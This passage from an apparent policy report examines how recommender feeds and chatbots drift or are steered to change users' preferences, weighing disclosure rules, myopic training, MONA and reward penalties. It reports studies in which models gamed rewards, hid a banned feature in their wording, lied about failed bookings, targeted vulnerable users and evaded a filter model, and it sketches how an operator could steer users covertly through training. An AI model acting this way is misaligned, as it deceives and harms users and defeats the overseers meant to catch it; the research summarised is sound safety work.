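An operator can disclose only what it knows. The notice that halved the political chatbot's influence quoted an instruction, and unintended drift involves no instruction to quote. The company whose video feed moved a woman from documentaries to arguments could fully comply with Article 27 by listing her watch history, the time she spends on each clip and the accounts she follows. The list would be true, but she could not tell from it where her tastes were heading. Likewise, a list of what Twitter's algorithm predicted in 2023 would not have revealed the anger that Milli and colleagues found in the tweets it selected.

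One reply is that companies should have to publish more than a list of criteria. They might have to disclose, for example, the metrics they use to judge an update, the reward signals they train on, or the measured effects on users. This would help with drift because the duty would apply whether or not anyone intended the drift. If OpenAI had announced in April 2025 that it was adding thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training, researchers who study sycophancy might have predicted that the model would become more sycophantic. But the announcement would have been only a clue, since OpenAI knew about the signal and still released the update.

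Publishing measured effects would address drift more directly, but only if the company has measured them. A duty to publish existing measurements would give companies a reason not to make any, much as the threat of punitive damages does, so the law would have to require measurement too. SB 243 contains a modest example. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many users they referred to crisis services. Even this count is hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the chatbot has become better at recognising it.

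Measuring changes in preferences is much harder. A company would need a comparison group that used a different feed, and it would need to ask people what they value as well as record what they watch. It would also need time. Let $s_t$ be the average share of viewing that goes to arguments after $t$ days. The measured effect is

$$\Delta_t = s_t^{\text{feed}} - s_t^{\text{comparison}}$$

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the feed adds 0.05 percentage points a day. A two-week test would find an effect of 0.7 points, but after two years the effect would be 36.5 points. A company could truthfully publish the two-week result, and most readers would ignore it. A useful disclosure rule would have to specify how long the test runs, and companies would object to keeping some users for years on a feed that earns less.

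Such figures would probably be more useful to regulators than to users. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that disclosure to oversight bodies is essential to understanding the aggregated risks of systems such as social media feeds. An average across millions of people tells one user little about how she has changed, and by the time she reads it she may prefer the new clips. A regulator could compare feeds and ask why one has changed people's preferences much more than another. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to consider their algorithms when they assess the risks they pose to society, but assessing those risks is different from measuring how people's preferences have changed.

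### What an operator can leave out

When steering is deliberate, the operator knows what to disclose but may not want to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their chatbot's real instructions because they had set it up themselves, with a prompt from an earlier experiment, and had no reason to hide them. They point out that in practice a notice quoting the instructions would depend on what the operator reports, and they recommend making the disclosures binding and open to audit. A voluntary promise to publish prompts can leave gaps, as xAI's did in July 2025.

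An operator could also publish its whole prompt and still hide the slant. Suppose it collects pairs of answers to political questions and trains the model to prefer whichever answer in each pair is kinder to the operator's favoured party. The system prompt could then ask only for helpful and balanced answers. The published text would be complete and accurate, but the model would still select facts that favour that party. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that small nudges, such as selective facts and unstated assumptions, can add up to considerable influence without being obvious to users.

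A disclosure duty should cover the operator's purpose, however the operator pursues it. An operator knows that it has made a model favour a party, whether it did so through training or a prompt. If it failed to disclose this, it would break the law, and an authority would not have to prove that any voter suffered significant harm, as the AI Act's ban requires it to do. This is the strongest case for disclosure against deliberate steering. The duty would do nothing about drift, because a company that did not intend to steer its model could truthfully declare no purpose.

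Honest disclosure would hurt operators, though. In the British experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions resisted it and supported stronger penalties against the campaign, so the operators with the most to hide would gain the most by staying silent. Users would rarely catch them. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to conceal the promotion, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% noticed any bias. Partial compliance might even help operators who don't disclose. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* cites research on fact-checking in which labelling some false stories made the unlabelled ones more believable. If the same holds for chatbots, which nobody seems to have tested, people might take the absence of a notice as a sign that a chatbot has not been instructed to influence them.

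## Does short-sighted optimisation prevent drift?

Companies can publish a feed's effects only after measuring them. Developers could instead try to prevent drift during training by making the system learn only from the next click. Changing a user's tastes would then bring the system no extra reward, because the additional clicks would come later. Researchers call this short-sightedness myopia.

### Clicks now and clicks later

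In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. At step $t$ the quantity it learns to maximise is usually a discounted sum:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. If $\gamma = 0$ or $H = 1$, only $r_t$ remains and the optimisation is myopic.

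Suppose a feed shows a user either item A or item B on each of five visits and is rewarded for each click. She clicks A with probability 0.60 whenever it appears. She clicks B with probability 0.50 at first, but each showing raises that by 0.10, up to 0.90. The click probability represents how much she likes each item.

| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
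| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Always B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 3.5 |

A system that plans over all five visits shows B every time, and a user who initially preferred A ends up much keener on B. A myopic system compares 0.60 for A with 0.50 for B and shows A. It faces the same comparison on the next visit, so her tastes don't change.

The incentive to influence her appears as the horizon grows. Over two visits A still scores higher, by 1.2 to 1.1. Over three visits the two tie at 1.8, and from four visits onwards converting her gives the higher total. Discounting can also remove the incentive, since over five visits B scores higher only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.57. A developer could therefore protect this user without setting $\gamma = 0$, but the safe value depends on how fast her tastes change, which nobody knows beforehand.

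Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive from hiding it. Designers can remove it by, for example, restricting the system so that it can't affect people in the relevant way. They hide it if they train the system as though its outputs had no effect on the user. Short-sighted optimisation hides the incentive, because changing the user's preferences would still bring more clicks. A later change to the training could make the system act on this incentive.

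### Drift without planning

If B starts at 0.62 instead of 0.50, the myopic system shows B, because 0.62 is more than 0.60. Each showing raises B, first to 0.72, then to 0.82, and by the fourth visit to the limit of 0.90. The user ends up as keen on B as she did under the planning system, although the myopic system had no incentive to change her preferences.

B can also get ahead by accident. Feeds show people some items more or less at random to find out what they like, and two random showings would lift B from 0.50 to 0.70. Once the company retrains the system on her new clicks, it will keep showing B.

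*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) studies this process mathematically. Let $\mu_t(a)$ be a user's interest in item $a$ at time $t$, which depends on what the system showed her before and how she responded. The distance between her present and original interests is

$$\|\mu_t - \mu_0\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_a \left(\mu_t(a) - \mu_0(a)\right)^2}$$

The paper calls her interests degenerate if this distance can grow without limit, and finds that mild conditions are enough for this to happen. Those conditions concern how her interests respond to recommendations, so a short horizon does not rule them out. However, the result assumes that being shown something changes how much she likes it, and real tastes presumably have limits.

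A field experiment shows how retraining can prolong a change in a real feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest, for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender training on people's responses to the videos and so continuing to show them related content.

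Luo and colleagues think these users had always liked celebrity videos, but the old system had shown them too few to collect evidence of this until the campaign forced it to. If so, the campaign revealed a taste that already existed. But a recommender would react the same way to clicks from a taste that the videos had just created, and the study measured use, not what people wanted. The study is good evidence that retraining can prolong a temporary change in what people see, even when the company wants the opposite, but weaker evidence of preference drift.

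Twitter's ranking in 2023 also suggests that an immediate objective is not enough to prevent drift. It scored each tweet by the reactions it was likely to get, which is a fairly short-sighted rule, yet it favoured angry tweets.

### Choosing between short-sighted models

Even a system trained with $\gamma = 0$ can learn to behave as if it planned ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the people or data they will later have to predict. A recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. Krueger et al. call an incentive to change users hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the system would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

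To test for this, they had an agent (a program that chooses actions) play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, cooperating or defecting in each round. Defecting gains the agent half a point immediately but loses it a full point in the next round, so always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ should still defect every time, and under ordinary training, agents almost always did.

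The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies settings such as the learning rate. Each agent still learned with $\gamma = 0$, but agents in large populations often cooperated, because those that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the loop compared them, so the loop copied them. In another test, the standard Q-learning algorithm, also with $\gamma = 0$, mostly cooperated in three out of five runs without any outer loop. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to coincide with the good scores that earlier cooperation had produced.

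Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that users become more interested in topics they are shown and return more often when they like what they see. Selection among 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that the problem gets worse as systems improve.

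Their remedy was context swapping, which rotates the systems among copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it has caused. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A product team can do by hand what the outer loop did. Suppose it compares two myopic models in the click example and does not retrain either during the test. One correctly estimates that the user will click B with probability 0.50, so it shows A. The other wrongly estimates 0.65, so it shows B. If the test lasts one visit, the accurate model wins by 0.60 expected clicks to 0.50. If it lasts five visits, the mistaken model wins by 3.5 to 3.0, and the team keeps the model that changed the user. This complicates the case for longer experiments. A company needs them to measure drift, but using them to pick whichever version gets the most clicks or return visits will favour versions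 that cause drift.

Companies have commercial reasons to care about later visits. *RecoMind* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for recommenders, says that short-term methods can produce repetitive and narrow content. Pinterest now includes later behaviour in its ranking. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for deeper sessions and for uses beyond a person's established interests, and reports that they improved engagement and retention in A/B tests. This shows that a company can gain by giving up short-sighted optimisation, though not that Pinterest is changing anyone's tastes in a way they would regret.

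With chatbots, short-sightedness can be part of the problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve people's well-being, points out that well-being changes slowly and is hard to observe, so developers train on quick signals such as engagement. Rewarding each turn of a conversation then favours agreeing with the user and keeping the conversation going. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) cites research linking the pursuit of immediate satisfaction to dependence and lost trust. Its method is less myopic because it predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods. OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback.

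### Planning with tastes held fixed

A short horizon also prevents harmless planning, such as building a user's loyalty through good service. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon but stop the system from counting gains that come through a change in the user. They apply this to "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be one example.

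Let $Z_a$ be the user's tastes as they would develop if the system took action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ her tastes under some default action $\bar a$. Ordinary training maximises the total reward $U(a, Z_a)$. A path-specific objective maximises $U(a, Z_{\bar a})$, the total reward that action $a$ would bring if her tastes developed as they would under the default. If her chance of clicking B in the click example stays at 0.50 under the default, five showings of B count as 2.5 clicks and five of A count as 3.0, so the system shows A however far ahead it plans.

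In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective scores its options as if the person would still be on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. A feed trained like this could still respond when a user's tastes changed for reasons unrelated to the feed.

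The researchers tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, protecting users' interests but letting the recommender build loyalty. They compared three defaults. The first froze interests at their starting point, the second simulated a recommender that chose at random, and the third assumed that each user's favourite topic would grow slightly more popular with them. All three slowed the drift without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping looked good early on because it slowed learning, but it led to more drift in the end.

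None of the three stopped the drift. Users in this simulation grow fonder of whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one shows them the same topics repeatedly. Drift can also occur in the click example. If B's click rate starts at 0.62 and the objective holds it there, five showings of B count as 3.1 clicks, compared with 3.0 for A, so the system shows B and the user's tastes shift.

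Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their method makes a system safe only if unintended side effects on the protected thing are unlikely to be bad, a property they call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be stable, because people already face influences from many directions, but they also describe a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising. The opinion changes in the X experiment are a reason not to rely on stability.

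The method also needs a baseline. Beyond a single step, no experiment can directly measure the required effect, because a user would have to react to a series of recommendations while her tastes developed as if she had never seen them. So the developers need a simulator or strong assumptions. They also have to find a way to observe people's tastes and decide which tastes to protect.

### Approval instead of planning

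Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take another approach, which keeps the optimisation short-sighted and gets the foresight from an overseer. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Its purpose is to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and in particular hacks that take several steps. At each step the system maximises only

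$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how far the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to predict this and must not base the approval on what actually happens next. The system can still learn behaviour that pays off later, but mainly in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivially easy tests. A model trained with MONA scored worse on its own tests but better on proper ones. In another, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. The ordinary model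 learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not. The last setting was a simple grid on which an ordinary agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice. MONA prevented this too.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), the independent researcher Heath returned to the camera task. In the data that the original team released, ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and MONA with none. Heath then replaced the original, perfectly informed overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. His best version never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. His training runs were very short, which probably explains much of the gap. Still, a system can avoid hacking by achieving very little, so a low hacking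 rate alone is weak evidence that the method is usable.

By design, MONA gives up strategies that the overseer can't understand, including good ones, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems. The approval signal is also easy to get wrong. When they based approval on how the loan task turned out after a frozen copy of the model had finished it, the model went back to its hidden use of nationality. A feed company might well make the same mistake, because the obvious way to judge a recommendation is to check how much earlier users clicked after seeing it. Approval based on those clicks would again reward changing the user.

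MONA does not prevent flattery, because a flattering answer scores well immediately and needs no plan. Liang and colleagues have proposed showing raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it, which might expose flattery. The MONA team prefers to avoid such feedback, because approval based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacks. A chatbot maker may therefore have to choose which problem to reduce, or find another way to detect flattery.

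None of these experiments involved anyone's tastes, but the click example suggests what approval could add. Suppose B starts at 0.62 and an overseer who thinks B is bad for the user gives it an approval of −0.05. B now scores 0.57, so the system shows A and the user's tastes do not drift. Myopia alone would have let them change. But the overseer has to decide that liking B would be worse for her, and make the same kind of judgement for every kind of item and user.

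### The operator can do the planning

An operator can also use approval to steer users deliberately. Suppose the operator wants the user to like B, perhaps because B favours the operator's party. It gives B an approval bonus of +0.15, so B scores 0.65 on the first visit and a system that looks only one click ahead shows it. After two visits, B scores 0.70 even without the bonus. The operator can then remove the bonus, and the system will keep showing B. From then on, the training objective is only the next click.

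The bedtime campaign followed much the same sequence, though the platform was trying to reduce use. According to Luo and colleagues, platforms routinely adjust ranking scores to promote influencers, sponsored videos and political messages. Neither the campaign nor these adjustments require a recommender with a long horizon.

A chatbot can shift opinions with even less optimisation, because the operator can write the desired view into its instructions. xAI's edits to Grok's instructions changed its answers one at a time, without any reward for later effects. In the British experiment on disclosure, a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy shifted opinions in a single conversation.

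Myopia could hinder an operator who wants the system to work out the method. Such an operator might reward a chatbot for a user's opinions a month later and leave it to discover that several friendly conversations should come before the political one. With $\gamma = 0$, training does not reward the early conversations for their later effects. The operator would have to script the sequence or approve each message according to how well it seemed to prepare the user for the political conversation. That takes more work, but campaign staff already plan this way. The operator also sets the discount factor, so it could raise $\gamma$.

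## Does changing the reward prevent drift?

The discount factor sets how much later clicks count, but the system is still rewarded for clicks. Developers could instead change the reward itself by subtracting points when a system moves a user's tastes away from a reference, rewarding what people say they value instead of what they click, or, in a chatbot, changing how much each signal adds to an answer's score. These changes have reduced drift or flattery in simulations and small tests. They also require someone to choose whose tastes the reward should respect, and an operator can use that choice to steer people.

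### A price on changing people

In the click example, a system that plans over five visits always shows B, because that brings 3.5 expected clicks and always showing A brings 3.0. Along the way the chance that the user clicks B rises from 0.50 to 0.90. The developer can charge the system for that rise:

$$\text{score} = \text{expected clicks} - \lambda \, |p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{ref}}|$$

Here $p_{\text{end}}$ is B's click rate after the last visit, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If the reference is 0.50, where the user started, always showing A incurs no penalty and still scores 3.0, while always showing B scores $3.5 - 0.4\lambda$. When $\lambda$ exceeds 1.25, always showing A scores higher than always showing B or any mixture of the two.

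The penalty's weight must grow with the horizon. Over ten visits, B brings 8.0 clicks and A brings 6.0, so a penalty applied once at the end needs a weight above 5 to protect the same user. Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish removing the incentive to influence a user from hiding it. A heavy enough penalty may remove the incentive, whereas short-sighted training only hides it.

A real company has to estimate $p_{\text{end}}$, and *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this before a new recommender goes live. The method trains a model on records of what past users saw and chose. At each step, the model estimates a user's current tastes, and a fixed rule turns those tastes into the probability that she picks each item. To simulate the effect of a new recommender, the model predicts her choice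 among the items the recommender would show her, adds that choice to her history and predicts the next one. The company can then estimate how her tastes would change before exposing any users to the new recommender.

They list a few preference shifts that they trust, call these "safe", and penalise movement away from them, without trying to define a bad shift. One safe shift is no shift at all, and another is the change a user would undergo if she saw items chosen at random. Ideally they would want to know how her tastes would develop if she could see and take in all available content. Nobody can do that, so the data does not exist, but a random feed at least takes the choice of items away from the recommender.

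The reward then scores each item that the user picks three times:

$$\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) + \hat r_t(u_0) + \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

where $\hat r_t(u)$ is how engaging the item chosen at step $t$ would be to someone with tastes $u$. The three sets of tastes are those she has developed under the recommender $\pi$, those she started with, and those she would have developed with the random feed. If her present self loves an item that the other two would have ignored, the recommender has probably moved her.

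The researchers tested this on simulated users with similar initial tastes. They made users' choices easier to predict for some tastes than for others, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift users toward the more predictable tastes.

| Recommender | Engagement, tastes as they became | Engagement, initial tastes | Engagement, random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
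| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the planning system got the most engagement by driving users into one small region, where they chose items they would not originally have liked. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty kept the planning system's users much closer to the safe shifts but cut its engagement by about 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, though a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

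The sum favours the penalised systems because they were trained on it. The method faces a harder test when developers have to learn how users behave. When the planners were trained on a learned model of users and scored by the simulation's true rules, the penalised one reached 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model made manipulation look milder than it was, giving 8.91 to an unpenalised system whose true score was 6.33, but it still ranked that system below the penalised one.

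All of this happened in a simulation that the researchers designed to reward manipulation. They expect real tastes to be harder to model because tastes also depend on beliefs about the world. Their method needs an assumption about how tastes turn into choices. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so a company could check only whether the model predicts clicks.

### The reference can point the wrong way

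So far the penalty has protected the user's initial tastes. Suppose the developer instead sets the reference at 0.90 and keeps everything else the same, including the penalty weight of 1.5. Over five visits, always showing B now scores the full 3.5 because B's click rate ends at the reference. Always showing A scores 2.4 because B's click rate ends 0.40 below the reference.

Over five visits, the system would show B even without a penalty, so the penalty's effect is clearer over two. Without a penalty, A wins by 1.2 to 1.1 and the user's tastes don't change. With the reference at 0.90, the penalty that previously protected her tastes rewards the system for changing them. A scores $1.2 - 0.6 = 0.6$. Two showings of B raise its click rate to 0.70, so B scores $1.1 - 0.3 = 0.8$, and the system shows B. The same happens at any penalty weight above 0.5.

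A developer could choose 0.90 in good faith. It might be the average among all users, or this user's own click rate after years with an earlier feed. In the second case, the penalty would preserve the old drift and discourage any recovery from it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a related problem "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his tastes, the best policy by that record is to keep showing him conspiracy content, and to win him back if he loses interest. Recording his tastes again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to remain one. In a similar example, the developers of a therapy chatbot learn what a patient, Charlie, approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come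 to question them.

Using a random feed as the baseline allows people's preferences to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but consider the random feed only a pragmatic choice. Few people want the tastes that random videos would give them. A system that keeps their preferences close to that baseline also misses chances to help them change in ways they would welcome.

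Kanwal and Tran propose a looser rule, "bounded influence", which limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences over a given period, measured against a reference policy. When nobody can observe preferences directly, they suggest comparing what people choose in the same situation after living with each policy. This is practical and more informative than comparing clicks on two different feeds, because those clicks depend partly on what each feed offers.

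The cap has to limit the total change as well as its speed. A limit of 0.1 percentage points a day would not have stopped the feed that moved a woman from documentaries to arguments over two years, because it moved her at half that speed. Kanwal and Tran also accept that the right reference depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. So a company that runs one feed for teenagers and pensioners in fifty countries would need many references and would have to justify each one.

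### Asking people what they want

If clicks are a poor guide to what readers want, companies could ask them instead. Economists call what people choose their revealed preferences and what they say they want their stated preferences. In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues also ranked the tweets by readers' stated preferences. The new ranking contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards the other side, though it may also have reinforced echo chambers. This result doesn't show how readers' tastes would develop if they used such a feed over time.

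Stated preferences have known weaknesses. People misreport what they want, and the wording of a question affects the answer, as Ashton and Franklin note. Instant ratings also differ from considered ones. Developers could train models to serve users' well-being or autonomy. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the models would then have to weigh what users want in the moment, such as more engagement, against what they say they want after reflection, such as a more fulfilling life.

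Considered judgements can drift too. In the click example, the reward could instead be a rating the user gives after thinking about the visit. She rates A at 0.70 each time, and her rating of B rises from 0.50 to 0.90, just as the click rate did. A and B now tie at 3.5 after five visits, and B wins from six onwards, compared with four when the system counted clicks. Because she scores A higher on reflection, the system needs more visits to gain from changing her preference. A system that looks far enough ahead will still change it, because its actions affect the ratings it collects.

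Ashton and Franklin would ask instead about a person's meta-preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A penalty on every preference shift would deny him the help he wants. In their view, whether a shift is manipulative or welcome depends on the user's own view of it, which no causal analysis of the recommender can provide.

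In the click example, this would mean a different penalty for each user. A woman who wishes she liked B could switch the penalty off, and one who regards B as a guilty pleasure could raise it. Ashton and Franklin suggest two ways to find out what a user wants. A recommender that could predict how an item would change her tastes might ask for her consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also tell her what it has inferred, such as that she likes 1970s musicals. If she rejects the inference, the system can treat her clicks on musicals as an anomaly instead of a new taste.

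The second idea seems easy to apply and useful now. The first requires accurate predictions about individual people, which simulations of average drift do not provide. Few people would also read a consent notice before every video. Meta-preferences are usually steadier than preferences. For example, a burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could alter a user's meta-preferences until she approved of the change it was making to her preferences, though they do not know how easy this would be.

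### Which Bob should do the rating?

None of these questions has a neutral answer. The developer has to decide which version of a person should do the rating, and that choice changes which policy scores best.

If the reward uses Bob's ratings as he gives them, a system that plans far enough ahead converts him to conspiracy theories. If only his final self's ratings count, the system has reason to convert him even in a single round, because the converted Bob approves of what happened. If only his initial self's ratings count, the system leaves him alone, or keeps him from changing if he started as a conspiracy theorist.

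Counting the initial self does not even guarantee that the system will leave people's tastes alone. Adapting an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the researchers imagine a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant encourages him until he becomes one. He finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the Derek who set the goal would have wanted that.

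Developers could pick one set of preferences as the correct one, such as those a person would have without cognitive biases. That works if they pick well, but it gives them authority over what the person ought to want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think no single definition of the best behaviour may be available. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. However, an AI's developer might earn more if a person's wishes change in a particular direction, which is seldom true of a friend.

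### Reweighting a chatbot's rewards

A chatbot's developers face a version of this question when they decide how much a user's approval should count. Training on human feedback usually counts a judgement that someone makes after reading the answer, so flattering that person or hiding the answer's shortcomings can raise the rating. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare this to counting only Bob's final self.

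The obvious remedy for a case like GPT-4o's is to reduce the weight of users' ratings, but a weight that protects the typical user can leave others exposed. With the invented scores used earlier for GPT-4o, flattery beats the honest answer when the weight $w$ is above 0.4, so it loses at a weight of 0.3. Suppose, though, that a few users like flattery more and rate it at 1.5 instead of 1.0. For them, flattery scores $0.6 + 0.3 \times 1.5 = 1.05$ and beats the honest answer's 1.0. Because these users are few, they would barely affect an average over all conversations.

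*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can lead a model to find users who are easy to manipulate. The experiment took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence, agreed with extreme political opinions, and claimed to have booked tickets when the booking had failed. The training looked only one or two steps ahead, but this did not prevent the harmful behaviour.

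The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with the other 98%. Widely used tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update could miss this kind of flattery if all their questions come from an average user.

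Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even at up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's benchmark scores. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped more but sometimes backfired. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the failed booking and instead began to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the second model to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

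The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on real people's judgements had similar but milder effects. The model was also tiny by present standards, though the larger Gemma-2 models they tried went wrong in the same way. The best reason to take the result seriously is that it doesn't depend on most people being gullible, and a company with hundreds of millions of users certainly has some who reward bad advice.

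Shifting weight from users to paid raters should reduce this targeting, because the model normally knows nothing about its rater. But paid raters, like other people, tend to prefer answers they agree with. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in all five leading assistants they tested. They also found that human preference data tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. If that tendency raised the flattering answer's main score from 0.6 to 0.9, the flattering answer would win at any user weight above 0.1.

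Developers can also optimise less strongly for the reward. One way to use a reward is to have the model write $N$ answers and keep the one that scores highest, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats $N$ as a measure of optimisation pressure. Suppose a model flatters in one answer out of ten and the reward always prefers a flattering answer. If the model writes one answer, 10% of users get flattery. With eight answers, 57% do, and with sixteen, 81% do. A smaller $N$ limits the damage from a bad reward, but it also limits the gain from whatever the reward measures well.

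A newer approach is to allow some bad feedback in training but label it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a plain-language note to each training example, describing how faithfully its feedback reflects what the developers want. When people use the finished model, the developers tell it that a reliable monitor is judging its answers. The researchers deliberately rewarded bias in one test and agreement with the user in another. In both, the model behaved better than one trained on the same feedback without notes.

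This method would suit a signal like ChatGPT's thumbs-up, which a company knows is unreliable but wants to keep. It helps only where developers recognise the bad feedback, and OpenAI had thought its new signal was beneficial. The method may also leave the flattery in the model, where a different note could bring it back, so who writes the note would matter a lot.

Other training remedies have had mixed success, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Rewarding true statements requires developers to define truth, and can end up favouring deception that is harder to detect. Training for another goal can also bring flattery back, for example when a company wants a friendlier chatbot. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research that found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

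### Rewarding the influence you want

Nothing in these methods stops an operator who intends to steer, because the operator can simply reward the influence it wants.

Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), shows how small the change can be. He simulated a news platform whose users hold political beliefs on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Content close to a user's view pulls her towards it, and strongly opposing content pushes her away from it. Users who see too little that interests them may leave. The recommender knows only what it has shown each user and what she clicked.

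Sparr trained three versions of the same system that differed only in which clicks earned a point. One earned a point for every click, one only for clicks on far-left or far-right content, and one only for clicks on the three categories nearest the centre. He tested each on 1,000 simulated users. The version rewarded for extreme content moved most of them to the ends of the political scale. With users who leaned slightly left or right, it began with content they already agreed with and switched to extreme content once they were clicking regularly. The version rewarded for moderate content moved users' views towards the centre.

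Users clicked 59% of the items from the polarising version, compared with 60% for the version that rewarded every click, and 18% of users left the platform, compared with 15%. Sparr sees such losses as a strong argument against deploying a manipulative system. But an owner or paying client with a political aim might accept a click rate one percentage point lower. The moderating version lost more, with a click rate of 51% and 23% of users leaving, probably because opposing content could help to polarise people but not to bring them together.

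Sparr wrote the rules of opinion change into the simulation, so it cannot show that a real feed would move people's opinions this far. It does show that an operator can pursue its purpose through the reward alone, with no instruction for a user to read. The version that rewarded every click also gathered people into clusters on the left and right, although no one intended this.

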